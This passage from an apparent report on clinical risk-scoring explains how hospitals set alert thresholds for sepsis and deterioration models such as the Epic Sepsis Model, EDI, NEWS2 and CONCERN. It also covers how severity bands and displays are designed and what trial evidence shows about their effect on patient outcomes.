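The figure of eight evaluations per case assumes that staff evaluate each patient once, when the score first reaches 6, and that an alert is correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. The Michigan researchers also calculated that staff would need 109 evaluations to find one case if they evaluated the patient every time the score crossed the threshold and counted only sepsis that developed within the next four hours.

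Both changes increase the number of evaluations per sepsis case. At Michigan, 12 of every 100 flagged patients eventually developed sepsis, which is about 8 evaluations per case if staff evaluate each patient once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each patient's score crosses the threshold five times during the stay, and that only 5 of the 12 develop sepsis within four hours of a crossing. Staff now make 500 evaluations instead of 100, and an alert on Monday for a patient who becomes septic on Thursday counts as false instead of correct. The result is 500 ÷ 5, or 100 evaluations per case, with the same patients and scores.

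Both figures are correct, but they suit different uses. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay can reasonably use the lower figure. A doctor deciding whether to start antibiotics now needs the higher figure, because an alert with a 1-in-109 chance of sepsis in the next four hours is a weak reason to treat.

The newer version of the ESM has the same problem, though less severely. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of their four health systems so that the model would catch 60% of cases. When they counted each score separately, staff would have had to handle 24 to 69 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next four hours, and 21 to 35 for each case in the next 12 hours. Over the whole stay, the range was 4 to 8.

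### Epic's reply and the county hospitals

Epic objected to the threshold in the Michigan study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that a score of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net". Epic said attending physicians and nurses should get a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. It added that hospitals need to analyse their own data and tune the model before using it, and that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

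Epic was right that different staff need different thresholds. A response team whose job is to check on patients can tolerate more false alarms than a doctor with 20 other patients to see. But a threshold of 6 missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would not have caught them. Every patient who reaches a score of 8 has also reached 6, so raising the threshold can only reduce the 843 cases caught.

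Two public hospitals in Houston, Texas, later used the same version at the same threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers all 145,885 adult emergency department encounters there in 2023. Clinicians saw a pop-up if they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6.

| | Sepsis within 6 hours of the alert | Sepsis at any time in the encounter |
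|---|---|---|
| Encounters with an alert | 7,183 | 7,183 |
| Correct alerts | 550 | 2,253 |
| PPV | 7.6% | 31.4% |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% | 41.5% |
| Evaluations per case | 13 | 3 |

The same threshold produced alerts in 4.9% of encounters, compared with 18% of stays at Michigan, probably because most people who visit an emergency department are not very ill and soon go home. The PPV over the whole encounter was also much higher than Michigan's 12%. But in half of the 2,253 correct cases, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

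The six-hour sensitivity also overstates how well the alerts performed, because Ostermayer and colleagues moved the 1,703 patients whose sepsis fell outside the six-hour window into the "no sepsis" group. This reduced the number of cases from 5,433 to 3,730. The alerts caught 10% of all 5,433 cases within six hours. The alert was also live, and Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge that it may have led doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was.

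The Houston data therefore only partly support Epic's position. A threshold of 6 need not overwhelm a hospital with alerts, but it still missed most of the cases, and many alerts came too late to be warnings. Ostermayer and colleagues agree with Epic that hospitals should test separate thresholds for nurses and physicians.

### Net benefit

Sensitivity and PPV don't tell a hospital how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case. In 2006, Vickers and colleagues proposed a method called decision curve analysis, which asks clinicians to state that preference and then scores the system accordingly. The preference is a probability, p, the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to be alerted. The result is the net benefit, the measure that the Danish study used to compare NEWS with a more complex model. Written in full, it is:

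Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of correct alerts (true positives), FP the number of false alarms and N the number of patients. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the penalty for each false alarm. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a p of 10% means accepting nine false alarms for each true case. A p of 5% means accepting 19.

At Michigan, TP/N was 843 ÷ 38,455, or 0.0219, and FP/N was 6,128 ÷ 38,455, or 0.1594. With p at 10%, the net benefit is 0.0219 − (0.1594 ÷ 9), or about 0.004, which is equivalent to finding four cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* points out that the highest possible net benefit is the share of patients who have the event, so a perfect model would score 0.066 at Michigan.

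A hospital can also compare the model with alerting on no patients, which has a net benefit of zero, and with alerting on every patient, which catches all 2,552 cases but also produces 35,903 false alarms.

| p | False alarms accepted per case | ESM at a score of 6 | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.004 | −0.037 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −0.006 | −0.098 |

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to find the range of p in which an alert is useful, without working out the net benefit. The alert beats flagging nobody if its PPV is higher than p, and it beats flagging everybody if the event rate among unflagged patients is lower than p. At Michigan the PPV was 12.1% and the event rate among unflagged patients was 5.4%, so the alert at a score of 6 was worth having only for clinicians whose p lay between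 those two values. With p at 15%, the hospital would do better to switch the alert off, and with p at 5%, to treat every patient as flagged.

The value of p depends on what the alert asks people to do. If a nurse only has to look at the patient for two minutes, p can be very low. It should be higher if the alert tells a doctor to start a broad-spectrum antibiotic, since many flagged patients would take the drug without needing it. One trial of suicide-screening alerts used a threshold of 2%, which implies accepting 49 false alarms per true case if p is also 2%. That may be sensible when the event is a suicide attempt and the response is a short conversation.

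This calculation keeps the flagged group the same while p changes, because the published counts are for one threshold only. *Decision curve analysis* describes the full analysis, in which the system alerts on everyone whose predicted risk is at least p, so the flagged group changes with p. This works if the predicted risks are accurate, but the Michigan researchers found that the ESM's were not. A hospital with a poorly calibrated score can use its own past data to find the score at which patients' observed risk is p, and set the threshold there. It should look at patients right around that score, because the average risk of everyone above it will be higher.

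Flagging everyone scores well at p = 5% partly because the formula assumes that staff can respond to every alert. At Michigan, staff would have had to evaluate all 38,455 stays. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, developed a way to calculate the net benefit a hospital can achieve with limited resources.

### Absolute risk, top percentile or staff time

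Many programmes fix the threshold as an absolute risk, as doctors in English general practice do with QRISK. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes treatment guidance for the health service, recommends that doctors offer a statin to people whose ten-year cardiovascular risk is 10% or more. The same threshold applies to patients wherever they live, and each patient can discuss what a 10% risk means to them. But the number of people flagged depends on the population's level of risk, so a practice with many older patients will have far more to call in.

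The US Veterans Health Administration uses percentiles for its suicide and opioid programmes. REACH VET flags about the top 0.1% of patients at each facility. STORM requires staff to review the cases of patients above a percentile cutoff, which began at about the top 1% and was later widened to the top 5%. The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also used percentiles. A percentile threshold makes the workload predictable and works even with a poorly calibrated score, but it does not measure how much danger a patient is in. A patient just inside the top 0.1% at a small facility with healthier patients might not be flagged at a larger one with sicker patients.

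The choice between an absolute and a relative threshold matters most when the number of sick patients changes quickly. In a hypothetical hospital with 400 inpatients, 20 have a predicted risk of 10% or more in a quiet week, and 45 do during a flu outbreak. With an absolute threshold of 10%, alerts more than double in the week when staff are busiest. With a relative threshold at the top 5%, the software flags 20 patients in both weeks, so during the outbreak 25 patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more get no alert.

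Some hospitals choose the score that gives a particular sensitivity. Wong and colleagues did this in their research to compare the four health systems. To catch 60% of cases, they had to set the second ESM's threshold at 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Each system had tuned the model to its own data, which may explain part of the spread. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different sensitivity. At Epic's suggested starting value of 25, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory.

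A hospital can also set the threshold to produce only as many alerts as its staff can handle. In the Michigan data, a threshold of 6 would have flagged about 22 new patients a day, or roughly 150 a week. About 18 of the 150 had sepsis or would develop it, and about 4 received antibiotics late. Whether finding those 4 justifies 150 evaluations a week depends on who does the evaluations and what else they would be doing. If a dedicated nurse can see only 10 patients a day, the hospital must raise the threshold or leave more than half of the flagged patients unevaluated.

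### When staff cannot check everyone

Matching the number of alerts to the staff available isn't always the best choice. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) show why in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, using a mathematical model of a service with limited capacity. In the model, an alert makes a patient more likely to be checked but does not guarantee it. Staff also check some patients without an alert, for example because a colleague asks them to. If more patients need checking than staff have time for, the model assumes that the patients who get checked are chosen at random.

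Their example has 100 people and a service with room for 20. Each person has a 10% chance of asking for the service without an alert and a 60% chance with one. The true risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the score ranks everyone perfectly by risk. The last column of the table follows from these assumptions.

| Flagged | Requests from unflagged people | Requests from flagged people | People served | True cases served |
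|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 9 | 6 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 8 | 12 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 7 | 18 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 6 | 24 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging the top 10% leaves five places empty, which Chan and colleagues call underutilization. Flagging the top 20% fills the places exactly. Flagging the top 30% creates more requests than the service can meet, but the service reaches slightly more true cases because the added high-risk people take some places from unflagged, mostly low-risk people. At 40%, the newly flagged people have lower risks and begin to take places from the patients who need help most, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalization.

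Their general rule is to work out how many people the service must flag to fill its places, and how many it must flag to get the most true cases per place, and then to use whichever number is larger. The first number has a simple formula:

Share to flag = (places ÷ people − chance of a request without an alert) ÷ increase in that chance from an alert

Here it gives (0.2 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or 20%. With room for 40 people, it gives 60%.

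In this example, leaving places empty misses far more true cases than crowding-out does. A service with 40 places would serve 21 true cases if it flagged the top 40% and 26 if it flagged the top 60%. A service with 10 places would serve 7.1 if it flagged the top 30% and 7.0 if it flagged the top 40%. But half of the people in the example are true cases, a much larger share than on a hospital ward. Crowding-out matters more when the event is rare, because most of the people competing for a place are then in no danger.

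Chan and colleagues studied that situation using records from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospitals were considering putting patients above a sepsis threshold on a watch list for a physician assistant, a clinician who works under a doctor's supervision. Each physician assistant there covers about 200 patients per shift. In the simulation, the physician assistant could check between 10 and 100 patients per shift, and each patient had a 10% chance of needing a check without an alert and a 60% chance with one. A case counted as served if the physician assistant checked the patient during the eight hours in which sepsis developed.

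In one study, a hospital using a fixed threshold that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients regardless of staffing would have served up to 40% fewer true cases at some staffing levels than with the best threshold. To make up that loss without changing the threshold, it would have needed about 67% more staff time.

Chan and colleagues then compared the second ESM (AUROC 0.826) with their own gradient-boosted model (AUROC 0.806), using the best threshold for each. When the physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the assistant served more true cases with their model, by 13.1% on average and 22.8% at most. At those staffing levels the hospital would flag only the highest-risk patients, so most of what the AUROC measures did not matter. With the fewest checks available, the best threshold flagged about 9 of the 200 patients for their model and 16 for the ESM. Their model found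 more of the sepsis cases in that range, and the ESM's higher AUROC came from lower-risk patients whom the hospital would never flag.

The simulation's 10% and 60% are estimates from a clinician at the hospital, not measurements. The 60% also stays the same however many alerts the physician assistant receives, so the model leaves out alert fatigue. If many alerts make people less likely to respond, the best threshold would probably be higher than the simulation suggests. The simulation also treats every unflagged patient as equally likely to get a check, whereas the physician assistant's colleagues are more likely to ask for help with patients who look ill. In a separate calculation, Chan and colleagues found that crowding-out weakens when the unprompted requests are for sicker patients.

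Random allocation is the assumption a hospital can most easily change. If staff can see the scores and always start with the highest, low-risk patients don't take places from high-risk ones. Chan and colleagues found that the best threshold is then lower, and the service may even do best by flagging everyone. This suggests that the exact threshold matters less if staff actually work through a ranked list from the top.

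### Repeat alerts and rising scores

The number of alerts staff receive depends on how often the software scores patients as well as on the threshold. Software that scores patients every 15 minutes can find the same patient above the threshold 96 times a day. Hospitals therefore usually add a lockout, a period after an alert during which the software does not alert again for that patient. With an eight-hour lockout, a patient can trigger at most three alerts a day. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour lockout, the number of alerts fell substantially at all four health systems, but the positive predictive value stayed low.

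A lockout can also delay a more urgent alert. Suppose a patient arrives at 9 a.m. with a fast pulse and a score of 27, just over the threshold of 25. A nurse checks her and finds nothing alarming. At 2 p.m. her blood pressure falls and her score jumps to 60, but the lockout prevents another alert until 5 p.m.

Tuttle and colleagues found signs that this is common. At three hospitals in and around Boston, 13.6% of the scores in a patient's first two hours reached 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% of later ones. Of the sepsis cases, 72.4% began in the first 12 hours, so an alert in the first hour followed by an eight-hour lockout blocks further alerts during much of the time when sepsis is most likely to start. When they added such a lockout to their analysis of individual scores, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

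That drop probably overstates the harm to patients because the analysis doesn't account for what staff learned from the first alert. If the nurse took blood cultures at nine and came back every hour, the missing alert at two would make little difference. The harm is greatest when staff dismiss the first alert without seeing the patient and the software then suppresses further alerts for eight hours.

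If the software alerts every time a score crosses the threshold, a patient whose score moves between 64 and 66 all night can set off a dozen alerts at a threshold of 65 without any real change in condition. One remedy is to require the score to fall well below the threshold, say to 55, before another crossing can trigger an alert.

Hospitals can also set alerts for a rising score instead of a high one. Suppose one patient with severe lung disease has had an EDI of 70 for three days, while another has gone from 25 to 55 in six hours. A threshold of 65 flags only the first patient, whose condition the team already knows. An alert for a rise of at least 20 points in six hours flags only the second, who may be in more danger.

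Rising scores can mislead, however, because a score can go up when the data have changed but the patient is no sicker. If the software fills in a typical value for a missing blood test, the first real result may raise the score by 15 points. The starting score matters too. A 20-point rise may mean very little if it starts at 5 but a great deal if it starts at 55, so a rule based on rises usually needs a minimum score as well.

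Developers can build recent changes into the score, as eCART does with its 24-hour extremes of breathing rate and blood pressure, so that an ordinary threshold takes some account of a recent decline. But a patient's worst reading doesn't show whether they are now getting better or worse. Someone who was breathing 32 times a minute last night and is back to 16 this morning keeps the high value until that reading is 24 hours old.

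A hospital can also combine the two approaches by having the software override a lockout when the score rises a set amount above its level at the last alert. If that amount were 20 points, the woman whose score went from 27 to 60 would have triggered a new alert at 2 p.m., but a patient whose score stayed between 27 and 35 would not.

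## Showing severity: colour bands, numbers and icons

Staff have to judge how worried to be from a number that has turned red or an icon beside a patient's name, and they seldom see the threshold itself. The record can show the same score in several places, and each makes different things easy to notice.

### Where the score appears

When Houston Methodist switched to the EDI in October 2021, it showed the coloured number in most of the places the record allows. The hospital's *Epic Deterioration Index Replacing Rothman for Early Detection of At-Risk Patients* lists the nurses' overview report, an icon in the "Brain" (Epic's screen of a nurse's work for the shift), the doctors' summary report, the ward's display boards, and an optional column in the patient list.

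The patient list column is best for comparing patients. A doctor with 20 patients can see who has the highest score without opening a chart, but the column doesn't show the reason for the score and appears only if the doctor has added it. In the summary report, the doctor sees the score with the rest of the chart at hand and can look for what may have raised it. But the doctor must already have opened the chart to see the report, so it can't draw attention to a patient nobody was thinking about. A display board is visible to people who don't have their own list open, such as the nurse in charge of the shift. A trend graph shows direction, so a score of 55 that was 25 this morning looks different from one that has been 55 all week.

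Some hospitals also summarise many patients in one chart. MKUH's *Setting up the Rapid Response Dashboard* (2018), a guide for staff at a hospital in Milton Keynes, England, describes a pie chart that divides a list of patients into green, amber and red by early warning score. Users can click a segment and switch to a worklist to see the names. A newly added patient may not appear on the chart until staff record the next observations, which can take an hour or two.

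A score can be nearly useless if it is shown in the wrong place. Willis, Beacom and colleagues, in *Enhancing in-Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index*, describe a pilot from November 2023 to March 2024 on a 30-bed step-down unit, which takes patients who need more care than an ordinary ward gives. They put the index in a special patient list with space for notes, made charge nurses responsible for watching it, and used no pop-ups. Staff wrote a note after only 18 of 83 alerts, with a median delay of 11.7 hours, though they may have acted on others without writing anything down. In a survey of 14 nurses, all wanted the score somewhere else in the record, such as the Brain or the summary page, and 79% wanted a pop-up.

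### The bands of three scores

Hospitals that use the EDI choose their own colours and cut-offs. *Clinical Implementation of an AI Early Warning System Algorithm* (Meehan, Core and colleagues, 2024) reports those used in a pilot at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, and the trade publication Becker's reports those used at RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 12 hospitals in New Jersey.

| Band | Mayo Clinic | RWJBarnabas |
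|---|---|---|
| Low | Green, below 30 | Green, 0 to 30 |
| Middle | Orange, 30 to 60 | Yellow, 31 to 59 |
| High | Red, above 60 | Red, 60 or more |

A score of exactly 60 is orange at Mayo and red at RWJBarnabas. A score of 62 is red at both but would not trigger the alert at Stanford, where the threshold is 65. Gallo and colleagues chose 65 because it performed best in a validation study, with a PPV and a sensitivity of 20% each. RWJBarnabas set its bands after finding that the alerts were too sensitive. None of these choices is clearly right, and *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* calls the best score for triggering action unclear.

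NEWS2, by contrast, has the same bands in every hospital. The table is based on the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and its companion chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

| NEWS2 score | Risk | Minimum observations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1 to 4 | Low | Every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
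| 3 points for any one measurement | Low to medium | Hourly | The patient's medical team reviews the cause |
| 5 to 6 | Medium | Hourly | Urgent assessment by clinicians skilled in acute illness |
| 7 or more | High | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team that includes critical-care skills |

The third row is the single-parameter trigger, which exists because some readings, such as a pulse of 40 or less, are too abnormal to ignore even if everything else is normal. The original NEWS of 2012 treated a score of 3 on one parameter as equal to a total of 5. In its report on NEWS2, the Royal College of Physicians (2017) cites an analysis of a large set of patient data in which escalating care whenever one parameter scored 3 would have raised the workload by 40% and the detection of adverse outcomes by only 3%. The College therefore reduced the response to a review, usually by a ward doctor.

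A rule based only on extreme readings would also miss some very sick patients. Someone can score 2 points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, for a total of 12, far into the top band, without scoring 3 on any item. The woman with pneumonia, breathing 26 times a minute on oxygen, scores 3 for her breathing rate and 2 for the oxygen, which is enough to reach the medium band.

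The electronic Frailty Index has four bands: fit, mild frailty, moderate frailty and severe frailty. The score is the share of 36 listed health problems that a patient has, and the usual cut-offs are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.36. A patient with 12 problems is in the moderate band, and one with 13 is in the severe band. Every general practice in England had the index by July 2025, according to the health research funder NIHR (2025).

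The frailty band affects what the practice has to do. General practitioners have had to identify frail patients aged 65 and over since their 2017/18 contract, according to NHS England's *Identifying frailty*. NHS England's *Electronic Frailty Index* says patients with severe frailty, about 3% of people over 65, should get a yearly medicines review and, where appropriate, a check of their risk of falling. For the 12% or so with moderate frailty, the practice only has to consider these.

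NHS England says the index finds groups of people who are likely to be frail but cannot diagnose an individual, so a clinician has to confirm each case. Some practices skipped that step and entered a frailty diagnosis for everyone above a cut-off. NHS England told them either to delete the entries and start again or to review every patient they had labelled severely frail. The share of patients in the severe band can be well above 3% if a practice has many very old patients or keeps fuller records. A newer version, eFI2, draws on linked medical, community and social care records, according to Healthcare Management's *Electronic Frailty Index updated*, so it may depend less on how thoroughly one practice enters its codes.

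### What a band hides

At RWJBarnabas, an EDI of 59 is shown in yellow and 61 in red, although the difference could come from repeating one pulse measurement. A score of 95 is the same red as 61.

The Royal College of Physicians report gives figures for 2,003 patients with sepsis, based on the first NEWS recorded in the emergency department.

| First NEWS | NEWS2 band | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
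| 0 to 4 | Low | 5.5% |
| 5 to 6 | Medium | 11.3% |
| 7 to 8 | High | 13.3% |
| 9 to 20 | High | 27.6% |

The 30-day death rate doubles across the cut-off at 5 but rises only from 11.3% to 13.3% across the cut-off at 7. The high band also groups patients at 13.3% with patients at twice that risk. NEWS is meant to predict outcomes over the next day, so 30-day deaths are an imperfect test of its bands. But a doctor who sees only the colour can't tell which of four red patients to visit first. Printing the number beside the colour solves most of this problem.

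The middle band can be too wide to be informative. In the Mayo pilot, which covered 2,206 hospital stays, patients who had no adverse event had an average EDI of 32 at three hours after admission and an average peak of 43.6. Orange was therefore the normal colour for these patients, so staff had little reason to react to it.

A green score, or any score that isn't red, can falsely reassure staff. In the same pilot, 87 patients had an adverse event, meaning a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care, an assessment by the rapid response team or death. The score went above 60, the threshold for red, in about 52 of them, so the other 35 or so were never red. About 1.8% of the patients who were never red had an event, compared with 3.9% of all patients. Some Mayo staff also complained that patients who were visibly getting worse had low scores.

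NEWS2 adds 2 points for extra oxygen however much the patient needs, so someone who goes from 2 litres a minute to 10 can keep the same score if the oxygen keeps their saturation up. In *The National Early Warning Score*, the Royal College of Physicians warns about this for patients with COVID-19, whose oxygen needs can rise quickly, and tells staff to call a senior clinician about any increase. The college's general rule is that clinicians must escalate care whenever they are more worried than the score suggests.

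A misleadingly low band also delays the next score, which could correct it. Staff need to repeat observations only every four to six hours for a NEWS2 of 4, but every hour for a 5. A patient given a misleading 4 at 10 p.m. may not be scored again until 4 a.m.

In some outpatient systems, no clinician reviews a green result. *Use of Patient-Reported Outcome (PRO) Measures at Group and Patient Levels* describes WestChronic, which sends questionnaires to people with epilepsy and sorts the answers into red, yellow and green. After a green result, the software only schedules the next questionnaire. To reduce the risk, patients can overrule the result and ask for contact, and those who don't reply are marked red, so missing data lead to a check. The Rothman Index software instead uses a fifth colour, grey, for patients with too little data to score, according to its guide *Graph Features*.

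### How clinicians read a number, a colour or a probability

Few experiments have shown clinicians the same risk as a number, a colour and a probability and compared their decisions. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of staff who had used one particular display, and their opinions of the format are hard to separate from their opinions of the score.

In the Mayo pilot, 59% of the 44 nurses who responded said the EDI did not help with care, compared with 19% of the 47 doctors and other prescribers. The nurses preferred MEWS, a score based on five bedside measurements, possibly because they can see how each measurement changes it. Staff disliked not knowing how the EDI was calculated. About 80% of the prescribers thought an EDI score of 60 was the right cut-off for escalating care.

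People can easily misread a bare score from 0 to 100 as a percentage. At Mayo, about 18% of the patients whose EDI went above 60 had an adverse event, so reading a score of 61 as a 61% risk would have overestimated the danger more than threefold. A colour avoids that mistake, but clinicians then have to guess what risk red stands for, which differs between hospitals.

The hospital could instead state the observed risk, for example "18 in 100 patients with a score this high get worse". This is the most informative option, but probably also the one most likely to make doctors underestimate the risk. A doctor may think 18% is too low to act on, even though it is more than four times the ward average. It isn't known whether doctors shown that sentence would visit more or fewer patients than doctors shown a red square, but this would be fairly easy to test.

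### Colour conventions and colour-blind users

About 1 in 12 men and 1 in 200 women of northern European descent have difficulty telling red from green, the two colours that most severity displays rely on. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines therefore say that colour must not be the only way a page conveys information. In a patient list, this means adding a number, a word or a distinct shape to each colour, and choosing colours that also differ in brightness.

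*Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* describes AlertWatch, which combines several of these signals. Informational alerts appear as black text with a black circle, and more important ones as red text with a red icon. The most severe have a flashing circle and scrolling red text. Colour-blind users can see the flashing. People looking at another part of the screen can see it too, so designers have to keep it for rare events.

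Staff learn what alarm colours mean from other equipment. The international standard for medical device alarms reserves flashing red for high priority and flashing yellow for medium priority, and allows steady cyan or yellow for low priority. A nurse who has worked near bedside monitors for years has learned that red means going to the patient at once, but red on the EDI at Mayo meant a risk of about one in six over the whole stay.

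Colours also mean different things within the same record. Orange is the middle of three bands on Mayo's EDI, but on the Rothman Index it means a high warning, above yellow and second only to red. The Rothman trend graph also uses colour to show where the patient was. According to *RI Data Points*, a red dot means intensive care and a black dot an ordinary ward, so a patient recovering well in intensive care has a row of red dots, while one getting worse on the ward has black ones. Munson Healthcare's *Alerts, Icons & Statuses for ED Nurses* (2021) describes an emergency department system in which green marks a patient whose orders are complete, though that patient may be very ill. New staff have to learn each of these meanings separately, and a hospital that adds a risk score should first check what the score's colours already mean on neighbouring screens.

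### Trends, uncertainty and reasons

Some displays show the trend in a patient's risk as well as the current score. The CoMET display, developed at the University of Virginia, draws each patient as a comet on a chart. The head's position shows the current risk of respiratory trouble on one axis and cardiovascular trouble on the other, both as multiples of the average patient's risk. The tail traces the previous three hours. A comet with a short tail in the low-risk corner represents a stable patient, while one with a long tail moving away from that corner represents a patient who is quickly getting worse.

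The Rothman software similarly marks the start of a warning with a red vertical line on an ordinary line graph. It also adds a triangle to patients whose warning level went up or down in the past four hours, which helps staff tell new changes from ones they already know about. The review *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a display by Drews and Doig for intensive care nurses that shows eight hours of each vital sign over a grey band marking the normal range. The review also found that clinicians can resist complete redesigns of the screens they know, so adding a small trend line to a familiar list may be safer.

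Displays rarely show how uncertain a score is. An EDI of 45 looks the same whether it is based on a full set of fresh results or the software has filled in half the inputs. For Duke University's deterioration score, the Duke Institute of Health Innovation quotes a message its software sends to a nurse's phone, which gives the patient's risk over the next 12 hours as "HIGH" and the time of the calculation, so the nurse can at least tell whether the estimate is old. But the message contains no number, and Duke plans to set the cut-offs for "CRITICAL", "HIGH" and "MEDIUM" separately for its Duke Regional hospital, partly according to how many patients the nurses there can see. The same word could then stand for different risks at two Duke hospitals.

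Duke is also considering adding flags for the kind of problem a patient may have. RWJBarnabas already includes the main reason in the texts it sends about red patients. Clinicians generally want such explanations. The Mayo staff complained that they couldn't see how the EDI worked. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarises interviews with 17 clinicians, whose trust in such scores depended partly on explanations and on whether the score matched their own impression of the patient.

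Trust is a weak test, however, because a convincing list of reasons could make a clinician accept a wrong score as easily as a right one. The reasons also explain the score rather than the illness. A patient's age of 88 may accurately be listed as the main factor, but nobody can act on it, whereas a nurse knows what to check when the main factor is a breathing rate that has risen since lunch. Reasons probably help most when they point to something recent, and designers could list only those.

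### How an outside program passes severity to the record

Many scores come from programs outside the record, which have to send the result in a format the record can read. A common standard for this is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), from the standards organisation HL7. FHIR divides health data into units called resources, and the one for predictions is RiskAssessment. It has fields for the patient, the data behind the estimate, the predicted outcome and the period the prediction covers. The program can express the risk as a probability, a coded label such as "high", or a multiple of the average risk.

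The probability field takes a percentage of up to 100, so a programmer could mistakenly put a raw score like the EDI there. An EDI of 67 would make a valid message, but every system that received it would treat it as a 67% risk. Raw scores belong in a different resource, Observation, which holds measurements. The probability field also accepts a range, such as 10% to 25%, so a program can send the uncertainty in an estimate, even if few screens would show it.

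RiskAssessment stores a prediction but does not display it. HL7 has another standard for that, CDS Hooks. At set moments, such as when a clinician opens a chart or signs an order, the record system contacts the outside program, which can return one or more "cards". Each card has a summary of less than 140 characters, a source and an indicator of urgency, which must be "info", "warning" or "critical".

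The standard does not specify how these levels look. One record may show a critical card in red at the top of a list, and another may show it as a pop-up, so the developer of a score can't know how forceful the warning will be. A program with four severity bands has to fit them into three levels. It will usually send no card for a low-risk patient. If the record also shows nothing when the program fails to respond, the clinician can't tell a low score from a broken connection.

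CDS Hooks also depends on someone using the record. If a patient's risk jumps at three in the morning and nobody opens the chart until seven, the card appears at seven. To alert staff sooner, a hospital needs another route, such as a message to a phone.

### The CONCERN trial

In a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, and colleagues would notice. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that electronic records lack equally noticeable visual cues. It describes the model behind CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), which is meant to infer a nurse's worry from how they write in the record.

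Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on them more often than the rules require and to add comments and notes. CONCERN uses these patterns from the past 24 hours to predict whether the patient will get worse in the next 24. It is meant to detect what nurses already suspect, since their suspicion may not have reached the doctor, although this would be a flaw in an ordinary sepsis model.

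Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested CONCERN in four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units, half to show the score and half to continue as usual. On the units with the score, every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team saw a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. The icon updated every hour and did not interrupt anyone. Double-clicking it opened details of the prediction. The hospitals' rules for escalating care stayed the same.

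The trial ran for a year in each health system, between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than 24 hours. The hazard ratio in the table compares how often an event occurred at any given time in the two groups, after adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar differences. A value below 1 favours the icon.

| First event in the stay | With icon (33,024 stays) | Without icon (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
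|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.53%) | 377 (1.35%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.42%) | 1,578 (5.66%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 (0.37%) | 128 (0.46%) | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon. That was 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays, or one fewer for every 250 patients by NEJM Journal Watch's calculation. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9% after adjustment, or about 2 more per 1,000 stays. The average stay was 6.6 days with the icon and 7.2 without. Rossetti and colleagues call this an 11.2% reduction, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%. They found no clear difference in cardiopulmonary arrests or in readmissions within 30 days.

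Rossetti and colleagues take the extra transfers as a sign that doctors moved patients to intensive care earlier, while treatment could still help. A later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, summarised by Columbia University, found fewer deaths and shorter stays among patients from units with the icon. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. If the icon led doctors to transfer less ill patients, the death rate among transferred patients would fall even if no individual did better.

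The death count may also leave out some deaths. The four events in the table and the patients who went home alive add up exactly to the number of stays in each group, so each stay seems to count only once, under its first event. A patient who died in intensive care after a transfer would then count only as a transfer. The 35.6% would apply only to deaths without an earlier event, and the extra transfers would have taken some deaths out of the count. They can't account for the whole result, since per 1,000 stays there were 2 more transfers and 4 fewer deaths.

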